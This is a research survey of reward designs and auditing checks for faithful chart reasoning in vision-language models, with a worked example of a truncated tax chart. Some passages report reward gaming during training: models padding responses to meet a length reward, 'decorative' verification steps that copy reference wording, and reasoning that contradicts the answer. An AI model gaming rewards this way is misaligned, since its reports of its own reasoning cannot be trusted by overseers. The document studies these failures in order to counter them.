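The answer is therefore worth one point out of roughly eight, so a response with a wrong answer but a good table can outscore one with the right answer but a poor table. The model also keeps learning from questions it always answers correctly, because its responses still differ in their tables and steps. A model can hardly rebuild an unfamiliar table without looking at the chart, so this part of the reward resembles the tasks that Ye and colleagues designed to be unsolvable without seeing the image.

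### Comparison with answer-only training

Sinha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 6,000 questions, 2,000 each from ChartQA, PlotQA (synthetic charts) and ChartFC (claims to confirm or reject). They then tested the model on unfamiliar charts from EvoChart and ChartQAPro.

| Model | ChartQA | PlotQA | ChartFC | EvoChart | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 82.0 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 48.7 | 25.7 |
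| Untrained, with table and steps | 73.1 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then answer reward | 84.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 |
| Format, length and answer rewards | 76.7 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 38.9 | 17.6 |
| The same plus chart type and table | 81.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 51.7 | 27.7 |
| All Chart-RVR rewards | 84.6 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 53.4 | 28.4 |

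On EvoChart, the type and table rewards raised the percentage of correct answers by almost 13 points over answer-only training. The step reward added less than two points on EvoChart and nearly 14 on ChartFC.

The revised paper's conclusion that plain GRPO is ineffective is too strong. Answer-only training raised accuracy on EvoChart by nine points over the untrained model writing in the same format, though it lowered accuracy on ChartFC by almost 11. Zhang and colleagues had better results with answer and format rewards in Chart-RL, where the same small model at least matched supervised fine-tuning. In the Chart-RVR experiment, the model had to write a table but received no reward for getting it right. Bad tables may have led it to answer wrongly on questions it would otherwise have got right.

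Chart-RVR also had more information to learn from. Its reference tables and steps came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that was given the correct answers. The fairest comparison is therefore with the model that was first trained to imitate those rationales and then trained on the answer reward. Chart-RVR beat that model by less than half a point on ChartQA and ChartFC but by eight points on EvoChart. Its advantage over supervised fine-tuning on EvoChart also remained when the researchers repeated the training on three different samples of questions.

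PlotQA is the exception. The untrained model scored 80.5% when it answered directly, about two points more than Chart-RVR. According to the revised paper, PlotQA requires little reasoning. For simple questions like these, writing out a table and steps gives users something to check but leads to slightly more wrong answers.

### Numbers that match the wrong bar

More correct answers don't establish that the rationales are faithful, so *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* also counts untraceable numbers. A program takes every number in the first three steps and looks for a match in the reference table:

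a number v is traceable if |v − u| / |u| ≤ 0.05 for at least one cell u

The table below gives the share of untraceable numbers, together with the error in the model's own table. The error is the share of missing headers plus the share of wrong cells, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Test | Untraceable numbers, % (untrained / supervised / Chart-RVR) | Table error (untrained / supervised / Chart-RVR) |
|---|---|---|
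| ChartQA | 15 / 11 / 10 | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.49 |
| PlotQA | 12 / 8 / 8 | 0.65 / 1.13 / 1.03 |
| EvoChart | 31 / 26 / 18 | 0.99 / 1.28 / 1.22 |
| ChartQAPro | 46 / 41 / 34 | 0.72 / 1.05 / 1.03 |

The drops on EvoChart and ChartQAPro are the most direct evidence that a training reward can reduce invented readings of charts. But the paper doesn't report these figures for answer-only training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the added rewards.

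A traceable number can still be wrong, because it only has to match some cell in the table. If a model gives the 2012 tax rate as 39.6%, the number passes because it is the value for 2013. The rationale with the invented gridlines would also pass, since 35 and 39.6 are in the table and 40 is within 5% of 39.6. When a chart has many values, almost any number in their range can pass. For example, eight values from 20 to 40, each larger than the last by the same percentage, make every number from 19 to 42 traceable. The measure can also reject correct numbers. If the model correctly calculates the rise of 4.6 points in its third step, that number counts as untraceable because no cell contains it.

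EvoChart and ChartQAPro don't come with data tables, so a model also produced the reference tables for these tests. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found very close agreement, including on charts where the values had to be estimated.

The table errors are harder to reconcile with the claim of faithful reading. On ChartQA, Chart-RVR's tables were worse than those from supervised fine-tuning. On all four tests shown, they were worse than the untrained model's, even though only Chart-RVR was rewarded for its tables. The revised paper highlights the small improvement over supervised fine-tuning on EvoChart and does not discuss the untrained model's better score. Exact matching may explain part of the discrepancy, because it marks every value wrong in a table whose values are all 1% off, even though the numbers remain traceable.

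### Steps that look like checking

The step reward has a different weakness. In the first version of the paper, Sinha and colleagues say it encourages reasoning to "stylistically follow an algorithmic skeleton". Two sentences that differ only in a number, such as "The first bar reads 35%" and "The first bar reads 38%", are likely to have similar vectors. A model can therefore earn most of this reward by using wording similar to the reference, even if it misreads the chart. In the revised version, they acknowledge that this reward only shapes the steps, and they rely on the other rewards for correctness.

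In one of the paper's failure cases, the trained model is asked for inflation in the G7 countries in 2023 and answers 6, but the correct value is 5. One of its last steps is "Verify the value, which is 6.0% for 2023." The instructions for writing the reference rationales asked for a final step that verifies the answer, so the model had many such sentences to imitate. The researchers call similar steps from the supervised model "decorative", which also describes this one.

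GPT-4o also rated the rationales from 1 to 5. Adding the step reward raised the average rating from 3.6 to 4.4 for how checkable the steps were, and from 3.4 to 4.3 for how well each step pointed to a specific part of the chart. Some of that improvement may be real, but a model would also acquire these qualities by copying the form of the reference. In a study, five volunteers mostly preferred Chart-RVR's rationales. All the answers they saw were correct, so the study doesn't test whether the rationales help people catch errors.

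The researchers had to revise even the length reward, the simplest in the sum. Early in training, some models padded their responses with blank lines or repeated steps to reach the required length. The researchers then gave partial credit for shorter responses and withheld the length reward from padded ones.

### A penalty for trap answers

Chart-RVR's rewards do not specifically address misleading charts. In *Navigating the Mirage*, Zhang and colleagues describe ChartCynics, a system that inspects a chart's axes and numbers separately before answering.

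A program crops and enlarges the chart's title, legend and both axes. A model examines these images without seeing the question or the answer options, so they can't bias its reading. It outputs a description, for instance that the value axis starts at 15,000, and an instruction, such as to ignore the heights of the bars and read the tick labels. Separately, text-recognition software copies the numbers and all other text printed on the chart into a structured document. A final model combines the two reports in five steps, ending with an explanation of why the trap answer is wrong.

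Both inspections are useful. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 46.9% of the questions correctly with only the extracted text, because it could not always tell a data label from an axis tick. It scored 57.4% with only the enlarged images and 60.7% with the whole system.

The researchers then trained the final model in two stages. In the first, it imitated 5,238 worked examples from a larger model that was given the underlying data and told which answers were traps. In the second, they used GRPO with a reward of +1 for the right answer and −2 for the trap answer, plus smaller rewards for reading the numbers, identifying the distortion, reasoning logically and using the right format.

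| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Trap answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45.6 | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| ChartCynics, untrained | 60.7 | 24.3 | 15.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.5 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| After GRPO | 74.4 | 11.2 | 14.4 |

The figures are percentages of 305 questions from Misleading ChartQA. About half of the 29-point gain in accuracy came from the inspections, before any training. GRPO added six points, or 18 questions. The plain model scored 52.1% in the paper's other test of it, and the total gain would be 22 points if measured from that score.

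To see what the penalty does, suppose a group of four responses contains one right answer, one trap answer and two other wrong answers. Assume the other wrong answers score 0, and ignore the smaller rewards.

| Response | Advantage with 0 for every wrong answer | Advantage with −2 for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| Each other wrong answer | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| Trap answer | −0.58 | −1.61 |

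The penalty pushes the model away from the trap much harder during training, but it also makes the two other wrong answers slightly more likely. It is useful when every answer in the group is wrong, because the model can still learn from the difference between a trap and another error. The model could learn to avoid traps by making other mistakes, but the results show no sign of this, as GRPO reduced both kinds of error. However, the researchers did not run GRPO without the penalty, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

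The reward for reading the numbers is lenient because it uses a rank correlation, which measures only whether the model's numbers are in the same order as the true ones. A model would earn full marks for reading the two tax bars as 1 and 5.6, which are their heights above the start of the axis, not their true values. The reward for identifying the distortion relies partly on keywords, which worked badly as a check on evidence in the safety experiments by Yao and colleagues. The description must also overlap with an expert's explanation, which makes the reward harder to earn with keywords alone.

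### How far the trap results extend

ChartCynics trained on 2,619 questions from the same benchmark as its main test. Chen and colleagues built that benchmark by varying seed questions for 60 combinations of misleader and chart type, with about 50 questions per combination. Unless the split kept the variations of each seed together, the model will have trained on questions very similar to many of those in the test.

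A second test, on 110 charts from earlier research, is more reassuring because training helped on charts outside the main benchmark. Accuracy rose from 35.5% for the model alone to 47.5% with the untrained system and 64.6% after training, while trap answers fell from 31.8% to 8.2%. The test is not completely separate, however, because its sources include CALVI, which Misleading ChartQA's experts also consulted for their seed questions.

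The method also depends on labelled traps, which ordinary chart datasets don't have. Developers who draw their own charts could compute some trap answers automatically. For instance, if a bar chart has a truncated axis and the question asks for a ratio, the trap answer is the ratio of the bars' drawn heights. Trap answers for cherry-picked data would be harder to compute, since they depend on what the chart leaves out.

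A system trained to detect misleading charts may also raise false alarms on ordinary ones. On 122 ordinary charts, the untrained version of ChartCynics answered 94.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, the specialized chart model. But the test did not include the trained version, which is the most likely to raise false alarms because all its training charts were misleading. It also did not include Qwen3-VL-8B without the inspections, so we can't tell whether the inspections helped or hurt on ordinary charts. Accuracy also doesn't measure false alarms directly, since a model can answer correctly while warning the reader about a flaw that isn't there.

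The inspections help stronger models too, without any training. They raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the main test from 70.5% to 81.3% and halved its trap answers, to 9.5%. For developers who can accept extra steps on every question, the inspections may be safer than training on a narrow set of misleading charts.

### Making faithful reasoning a requirement

When developers add several rewards together, a model can make up for weak reasoning by scoring higher on the others. Faithful GRPO, by Kancheti and colleagues, instead sets minimum standards. Training maximizes the reward for answers and format, subject to targets of 95% each for consistency (the reasoning leads to the answer) and grounding (the statements about the image are accurate). A third target is for how accurately the model marks the relevant regions of the image.

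Each target has a weight, which training adjusts after every batch:

new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (target − batch average)

If only 80% of responses are consistent, the weight for consistency rises by 0.0075. It keeps rising until the model meets the target, up to a maximum of 5, and falls once the model exceeds it. The method computes a separate advantage for each standard and then combines them:

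advantage = answer advantage + Σ (weight × advantage for that standard)

Consistency and grounding count only for responses with a right answer. Otherwise, the model could meet the targets with sound reasoning towards wrong answers.

In these experiments, the reasoning contradicted the answer in 7.4% of responses when reinforcement learning began. After 1,000 steps with rewards for only answers and format, that share had risen to 26.1%, even though accuracy had improved from 57.7% to 65.1%. The answer reward therefore made contradictions more common, at least on spatial questions.

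| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format reward | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Consistency and region rewards added | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Faithful GRPO, fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Faithful GRPO, adjusted weights | 67.2 | 1.7 |

The share of accurate statements about the image also rose with adjusted weights, from 72.7% to 86.0%. The model that judged the final responses was different from the one used in training, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting to one judge. But fixed weights did nearly as well, which suggests that the separate advantages matter more than the adjustable targets. On the hardest benchmark, about 40% of the statements were still inaccurate.

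Charts would be a new test for this method because Kancheti and colleagues removed charts and tables from their training data. The judges' instructions would also need to change, since the consistency judge is told to ignore numeric information, which makes up most of a chart rationale, and the grounding judge skips arithmetic. The grounding judge checks each statement against the image, so it could catch invented gridlines, but only if it read the chart better than the model being trained.

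### Questions about what the model sees

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, found that GRPO with an answer reward greatly reduced reasoning errors on a visual mathematics test but left perception errors almost unchanged. Calculation likewise improved more than reading in the chart recipes. The paper's method, PEARL, tests perception directly.

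For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a short checklist of simple questions about the image. On the tax chart, a checklist might ask for the label on each bar. The model answers the checklist several times, in separate responses from its attempts at the main question. If every checklist answer is wrong, training skips the main question. Otherwise, it scales the advantages for the main question:

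new advantage = old advantage × min(average checklist score, 0.5)

A response with an advantage of +1 keeps +0.2 if the model got 20% of the checklist right, and +0.5 if it got half or more right. The model also earns a reward for the checklist answers themselves.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 40.1% on six tests of mathematics and logic before training, 44.2% after training with GRPO and 47.9% after training with PEARL. The checklist reward seems to matter most, because PEARL scored only 44.8% without it. A short checklist tied to the main question worked better than a longer one that covered more of the image.

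PEARL's main limitation is that it tests whether the model can read the image but doesn't check whether a given rationale uses that reading. Suppose the model reads both tax labels correctly on the checklist, and one of its responses to the main question uses those labels while another uses invented gridlines. If both responses get the right answer, PEARL multiplies their advantages by the same 0.5, so training reinforces them equally.

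The researchers did not use a dedicated chart benchmark, but the idea suits charts well because developers who have the plotting code know the correct value of every label and where each axis starts. They could generate checklists about both without relying on another model to read the image.

### False impressions remain unrewarded and unpunished

| Method | Misreadings | Invented readings | False impressions | Evidence from charts |
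|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-RVR | Checks the table and answer | Reduces untraceable numbers | Not addressed | Yes |
| ChartCynics | Penalizes trap answers | Checks the order of the numbers | Indirectly, by naming the distortion | Yes, mainly misleading charts |
| Faithful GRPO | Checks statements about the image | Checks statements about the image | Not addressed | No |
| PEARL | Tests perception separately | Does not check the rationale | Not addressed | No |

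If a question asks for the new tax rate, the answer reward gives full marks to a response that states both rates correctly and answers 39.6%, even if it adds that the second bar is more than five times as tall as the first. The table behind the response can be perfect, a grounding judge would approve every statement in it, and the model could answer every checklist question correctly. Chart-RVR, Faithful GRPO and PEARL all check whether statements or readings are accurate, and every statement and reading in this response is accurate.

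ChartCynics comes closest to addressing the problem. It earns a reward for pointing out that an axis does not start at zero, and a reader who sees that explanation is more likely to judge the difference correctly. But the reward depends on naming the distortion and choosing the right option, not on what the reader believes afterwards.

A reward for avoiding false impressions would need a different kind of label. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of research on how models reason about people, describes one candidate, CHARTOM's index of how often a chart misleads human readers. That index rates charts, but training would need a score for each response. To get one, researchers would have to show people a model's description, ask them how large they think the difference in the chart is, and compare their estimates with the data. Mahbub and colleagues list the effect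 of misleading model responses on people as future work.

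## Tests that separate a sound quantitative claim from a plausible one

Suppose a model describes the Fox chart with the sentence "Rates would soar from 35% to 39.6%." Both numbers and the direction are right, so the sentence would pass most checks that developers use in training. But the rates may come from the model's training data instead of the chart, and the word "soar" may come from the bar heights, since the second bar is more than five times as tall as the first.

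An auditor can use seven checks to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers have published and tested some of them, and the others are proposals that follow from experiments on how people read charts.

| Check | Failure it can catch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or swap the image | Numbers that don't come from the chart | Tested |
| Change one fact | An answer that ignores the change | Tested on answers, a proposal for words such as "soar" |
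| Redraw the same data | An answer or word that follows the drawing | Tested on answers and ratings, a proposal for words |
| Extract the table and recompute | Misread values and bad arithmetic | Tested |
| Trace each number to a mark | Invented readings | Tested only in a looser form |
| Compare words of size with the data | Exaggerated or understated wording | Proposal |
| Ask readers what they believe | False impressions | Proposal for text written by models |

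The outcomes described for the tax sentence are worked examples, not the output of a particular model.

### Removing and changing the evidence

To check whether the numbers came from the chart, an auditor can replace the image with a gray canvas and ask the same question. If the model still gives 35% and 39.6%, it can get them from memory, though it may still have read them from the original chart. An unrelated chart, such as one of football clubs' revenues, is a stricter test, because a faithful model would reply that the chart doesn't show tax rates. If the model attributes the two rates to that chart, it has invented the reading.

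Twin charts differ in one fact, which makes memory less useful to a model. An auditor can also use them to test the word "soar" by shrinking the rise, for example by changing the second bar to 35.4% so that the rate rises by only 0.4 points, or about 1%. A model that still writes "soar" isn't matching its words to the size of the change. The auditor should require the exact printed values for this test, because under the usual 5% margin a model could answer 35% for both bars and pass.

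These tests cannot show whether a model's choice of word depends on the data or on the drawn bars, because the bar heights change with the data. On an axis that starts at 34, the bar for 35.4 is 40% taller than the bar for 35, and the bar for 39.6 is 460% taller. A model that compared only the heights might write "rise" for the small change and "soar" for the large one, and so appear to be using the data.

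### Redrawing the same data

To tell a sound claim from a merely plausible one, an auditor can redraw the chart without changing the data or the question. For the tax chart, that means starting the axis at zero. The model should give the same numbers and describe the change in equally strong words. If "soar" turns into "rise modestly", the original word came from the axis. Tonglet et al. and Mahbub et al. used such pairs of charts to test ratings, and researchers could do the same with free text. But a model that writes "soar" about both versions passes this test, even if the word is too strong for a 13% rise.

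In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when only the style of a chart does. They generated 1,050 questions with known answers, drew the data for each in eight styles and tested three small open models. The styles differed in details such as colours, fonts, gridlines and the plotting software. For answers that aren't numbers, they calculated

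agreement = renderings that get the most common answer / all renderings

If a model names the same bar for six of the eight renderings, agreement is 75%. For numeric answers, agreement is the share within 5% of the median.

Across the eight renderings, the models gave at least one dissenting answer on 59% to 73% of the questions. The plotting software mattered most. Two renderings from different programs were about 10 percentage points more likely to get different answers than two from the same program. Taking the most common or median answer across all eight raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 points over using a single rendering. Agreement across renderings was also a good guide to which answers were right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, agreement was higher on the right one about 86% to 91% of the time.

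Agreement can be high even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model's wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives. Neither alternative can make up more than half of all its answers, so any answer with more than 50% agreement must be right. But if the model always makes the same mistake, no level of agreement rules out an error. In the models that Khanbayov and Kurban tested, errors on questions where the most common answer was wrong were typically so concentrated that only agreement above 67% to 75% would have guaranteed a right answer. Even that calculation assumes many more than eight renderings.

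A truncated axis is likely to lead models to the same wrong answer repeatedly. Eight versions of the Fox chart in different colours, all with an axis that starts at 34, could each lead a model to claim that the rate rises more than fivefold. The auditor therefore has to change the axis itself. Khanbayov and Kurban changed only the style of synthetic charts and did not examine the models' wording, so their results support redrawing charts as a test of answers but not yet as a test of words like "soar".

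Agreement also works badly as a training target. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on its own most common answers, its answers agreed with each other more often on chart types left out of the fine-tuning, but the accuracy of its most common answers on those charts fell by 10 to 27 points across five runs. On chart types where its usual answer was already wrong, the training made it more consistently wrong.

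### Extracting the table and recomputing

An auditor who has a chart's data can check a claim without looking at the image. For the tax sentence, the calculation is (39.6 − 35) / 35, or 13%, and both numbers in the sentence are correct. Without the data, a person or a model must first read the values off the image, and any mistakes carry over into the calculation.

Tonglet and colleagues tested extraction while comparing six ways to help models with misleading charts. In four of them, the model saw the original chart along with the axis labels it had extracted, the data table it had extracted, both of these, or a warning that named the flaw. In table-based answering, a text-only model received the extracted table instead of the chart. In redrawing, the text-only model wrote code to plot the table, and the new chart replaced the original.

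| Method | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 22.4 / 48.4 | 24.5 / 56.5 | 23.8 / 57.3 |
| Chart and warning | 23.1 / 50.8 | 29.4 / 55.7 | 24.5 / 57.3 |
| Chart and axis labels | 21.7 / 48.4 | 28.0 / 51.6 | 23.8 / 56.5 |
| Chart and table | 28.0 / 50.0 | 21.0 / 46.8 | 25.9 / 50.8 |
| Chart, table and axis labels | 28.0 / 47.6 | 23.8 / 49.2 | 25.2 / 54.8 |
| Table-based answering | 42.0 / 41.1 | 39.9 / 47.6 | 44.1 / 52.4 |
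| Redrawn chart | 32.2 / 46.0 | 39.2 / 53.2 | 25.9 / 52.4 |

Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on misleading charts, then on well-made ones. Tonglet and colleagues report that table-based answering raised accuracy by 15.4 to 19.6 points on misleading charts but lowered it by up to 8.5 points on well-made ones. Some differences in the table are slightly larger. Redrawing had milder effects. It clearly helped two of the three models on misleading charts and caused no statistically significant loss on well-made ones.

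The same table helped little when the models could still see the chart, because they relied more on the image than the table. Warnings also had no significant effect, even though each one named the chart's actual flaw, which an auditor usually wouldn't know in advance. Removing the misleading chart helped these models more than adding information about it.

The accuracy of table-based answering depends on which model reads the table. When the text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered from tables that GPT-5 mini had extracted, it was less accurate than GPT-5 mini answering directly from the charts, by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on well-made ones. An auditor should therefore not pass the table to a weaker model.

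Extraction also fails on some kinds of chart. InternVL2.5-8B usually produced a correct table for charts with truncated axes, but it did so for only 8% of charts with 3D effects and for none with two value axes. In some cases, the text-only model correctly chose "not enough information" only because the extraction had lost some of the values. Even a correct table doesn't fix cherry-picking, because it contains only the years the chart shows.

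Redrawing also depends on extraction, and a neat new chart can make errors harder to notice. In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models build charts from long documents and scored the data separately from the finished chart. On charts based on market reports, Gemini 3 Pro passed 74% of the visual checks but scored only 0.20 out of 1 for finding the right source values. The plotting software matters too. Tonglet and colleagues redrew charts with Matplotlib's default settings, which start bars at zero but fit a line chart's axis to the data, so a redrawn line chart can still exaggerate a change.

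### When a direct comparison works better

Tables helped much less in a later test. Zhang and colleagues, who built ChartCynics, tried table-based answering and redrawing with Qwen3-VL-8B on Misleading ChartQA. The model scored 45.6% alone, 49.2% with table-based answering and 44.3% with redrawing. Table-based answering cut trap answers from 40.0% to 29.5%, but other errors rose from 14.4% to 21.3%. The model alone scored above 49.2% in another of their tests, so the small overall gain may not be real.

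Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, compared ways of checking whole descriptions of charts. They marked 938 points in 16 model-written descriptions as right or wrong. In one method, a vision-language model then looked for the errors by comparing each description with the image. In the other, a model extracted the data from the image and wrote code to test the description. They also tried both methods after breaking the descriptions into separate facts.

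Comparing the whole description with the image worked best, catching 88% of the errors. Code that tested separate facts caught 73%. Some of the extracted tables were wrong, and so was the logic of some programs. For example, one program confirmed a cluster of points by checking that a region contained at least one point. Flawed logic of this kind caused 20.3% of all mistakes that the four methods made, although only two of the methods used code.

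These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the charts differ. ChartFI uses complex charts from scientific papers, which were not selected to be misleading. Many are heatmaps, whose values are hard to copy into a table. Tonglet and colleagues used charts whose appearance suggests a wrong answer, so ignoring the appearance helped more. The tax chart has only two values, both printed, so a table is easy to extract and removes the exaggeration. A judge that used the image might approve "soar" because the bars exaggerate the change. For a dense but well-made heatmap, comparing the claim directly with the image is better.

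Mahbub and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of both by having a model write a structured description of the chart's values, axis ranges and, optionally, any unusual design features. The model then answers the question using the description and the image together. The prompts don't mention deception. The deception score, which measures how much further from the truth a misleading drawing moves the answer, fell for eight of ten models. It dropped from 0.50 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

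It is unclear why a table beside the image helped here when it had done little for the models that Tonglet and colleagues tested. Most of the models here were newer, and the descriptions contained more than a table. The measures also differ. A model's deception score can fall because it does better on misleading charts or because it does worse on faithful ones. With the method, Qwen3-VL-32B's overall score improved, but its score on truncated axes worsened from 0.15 to 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes identified an upside-down axis but still answered from the slope of the line.

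In *Charts-of-Thought*, Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025) used a single prompt to tell models to copy the chart's values into a table, sort them, compare the table with the chart, correct any errors and answer only from the corrected table. They tested the prompt on VLAT, the standard literacy test, with altered data.

| Model | Correct out of 53, ordinary prompt | Correct out of 53, *Charts-of-Thought* |
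|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.7 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.7 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.3 | 50.3 |

Both the table and the comparison with the chart seem to matter. In earlier trials, leaving out the table lowered accuracy by 18%, and adding the comparison raised it by 14%. But VLAT's charts are well made, so these results don't show that the prompt protects a model from misleading charts. In a separate test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the prompt reduced but didn't eliminate errors on axes that don't start at zero.

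### Tracing each number to a mark

A recalculation can confirm that the tax rate rises by 4.6 points, but it won't reveal that a model measured the rise against gridlines that don't exist. An auditor can catch that by listing every number in the response with the bar, point, label or line it supposedly comes from, then checking that each source is on the chart. In the tax sentence, 35% and 39.6% pass because they come from the labels above the first and second bars. The invented gridlines fail because they aren't on the chart.

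Numbers that the model calculates need a formula instead of a mark. For the rise of 4.6 points, the formula is 39.6 − 35, and each input must have its own mark. This test is stricter than the tracing measure used with Chart-RVR, because each number has to match its own mark rather than any value in the table.

When a chart has no printed values, the auditor also has to decide how exact a reading should be. In ChartCynics, Zhang and colleagues sensibly instruct the model to trust values printed on the bars or points and to be sceptical of values estimated from axis ticks. But they go too far in treating printed labels as beyond dispute. In one CALVI pie chart, for example, a slice labelled 40% fills more than half the circle. An auditor should compare the label with the drawing and report any conflict.

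Tracing reveals no fault in the tax sentence. Its two numbers have clear sources, but the auditor cannot trace "soar" to anything on the chart.

### Testing the word "soar"

Two studies measured what people mean by such words, but neither solves this problem. In *What Is the Difference Between a Mountain and a Molehill?*, Bromley and Setlur (2023) had 67 people attach words to parts of line charts. People used "soaring" for steeper lines than "taking off", and "tanking" for steeper falls than "slumping". The average slope for "taking off" was 0.7 when people also used "gradual" and 2.7 when they used "quick". But the researchers assigned topics and value ranges to the charts at random, so the results describe how steep the line is on the page, not how much the data changed.

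In *SlopeSeeker*, Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) used arrows instead of data. They showed 80 people arrows at 13 angles, from straight down to straight up, and asked which ones fitted each of 41 words. The resulting scale runs from "tanking" to "booming".

A scale based on slope would let a truncated axis justify an exaggerated word. If we draw the two tax rates as a line across a square plot, the line climbs at about 37 degrees when the vertical axis runs from 34 to 40 and about 7 degrees when it runs from 0 to 40. A model that followed the slope scale correctly would describe the same tax change differently on the two plots.

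The answer options that Mahbub and colleagues wrote for questions about trends have a similar weakness. They call an increase strong if it covers at least 75% of the value axis and slight if it covers less than 25%. These definitions work for comparing two charts with the same range, but the same increase can get different labels on different axes. The tax rise covers 77% of an axis from 34 to 40, which counts as strong, but only 12% of an axis from 0 to 40, which counts as slight.

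An auditor therefore needs a scale based on the data. For example, an editor might decide that a tax rate "edges up" if it grows by less than 5% of its old value, "rises" if it grows by 5% to 25%, "rises sharply" up to 50%, and "soars" beyond that. The tax rate grows by 13%, so the model should have written "rises". These cut-offs are illustrative, and another scale could lead to a different verdict. Measured by what a top earner keeps of each additional dollar, the same tax change is a 7% fall, from 65 cents to 60.4 cents. The editor could also compare the rise with past changes in the top rate.

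There is no general standard for choosing the right scale, as Correll and colleagues argue about chart axes. The auditor should at least state the scale and fix it before reading the model's response. Otherwise, the auditor can too easily choose a scale that gives the verdict they want.

The check also has to keep the model's exact words. When Wang and colleagues broke descriptions into separate facts, "significantly increase" sometimes became "increases". Their checkers then missed errors about the size of a change because only its direction remained. The same simplification would turn "rates would soar" into "rates would increase", which is true.

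### Asking readers what they believe

A reference scale tests whether "soar" suits the data, but not whether the word misleads anyone. To find that out, researchers would have to ask readers. They could randomly assign people to read either the model's sentence or a neutral one: "The top rate would rise by 4.6 percentage points, from 35% to 39.6%." Half of each group would also see the truncated chart.

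Everyone would then answer two questions. The first is how much more tax a person would pay, because of the increase, on $1,000 of income taxed at the top rate. The right answer is $46, but someone who mistook the change for a 4.6% increase in the old rate would answer about $16. The second is how big the increase is, answered on a slider from "very small" to "very big" like the one Wijnker and colleagues used.

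The experiment needs both questions because people can get the numbers right and still come away with an exaggerated impression, as they did in the truncation experiments by Correll and colleagues. If both groups answer $46 but those who read "soar" rate the increase as bigger, the word has changed their impression but not their knowledge of the amount. The researchers would still need a reference scale to judge which group's impression was right.

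Showing the chart to only half the readers matters because a chart and its text can reinforce each other. Bromley and Setlur describe research by Kim and colleagues in which readers took a chart's prominent feature as its main message when the text also emphasized it. When the text described a less prominent feature, readers relied mostly on the chart. "Soar" may therefore mislead readers more when it appears beside the truncated bars, and a neutral sentence may do little to correct the impression those bars leave.

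Such experiments are too slow and expensive to run on every response. They may be most useful for validating the cheaper checks on a sample. If responses that fail the wording check also make readers overestimate changes, developers could use that check to screen the rest.
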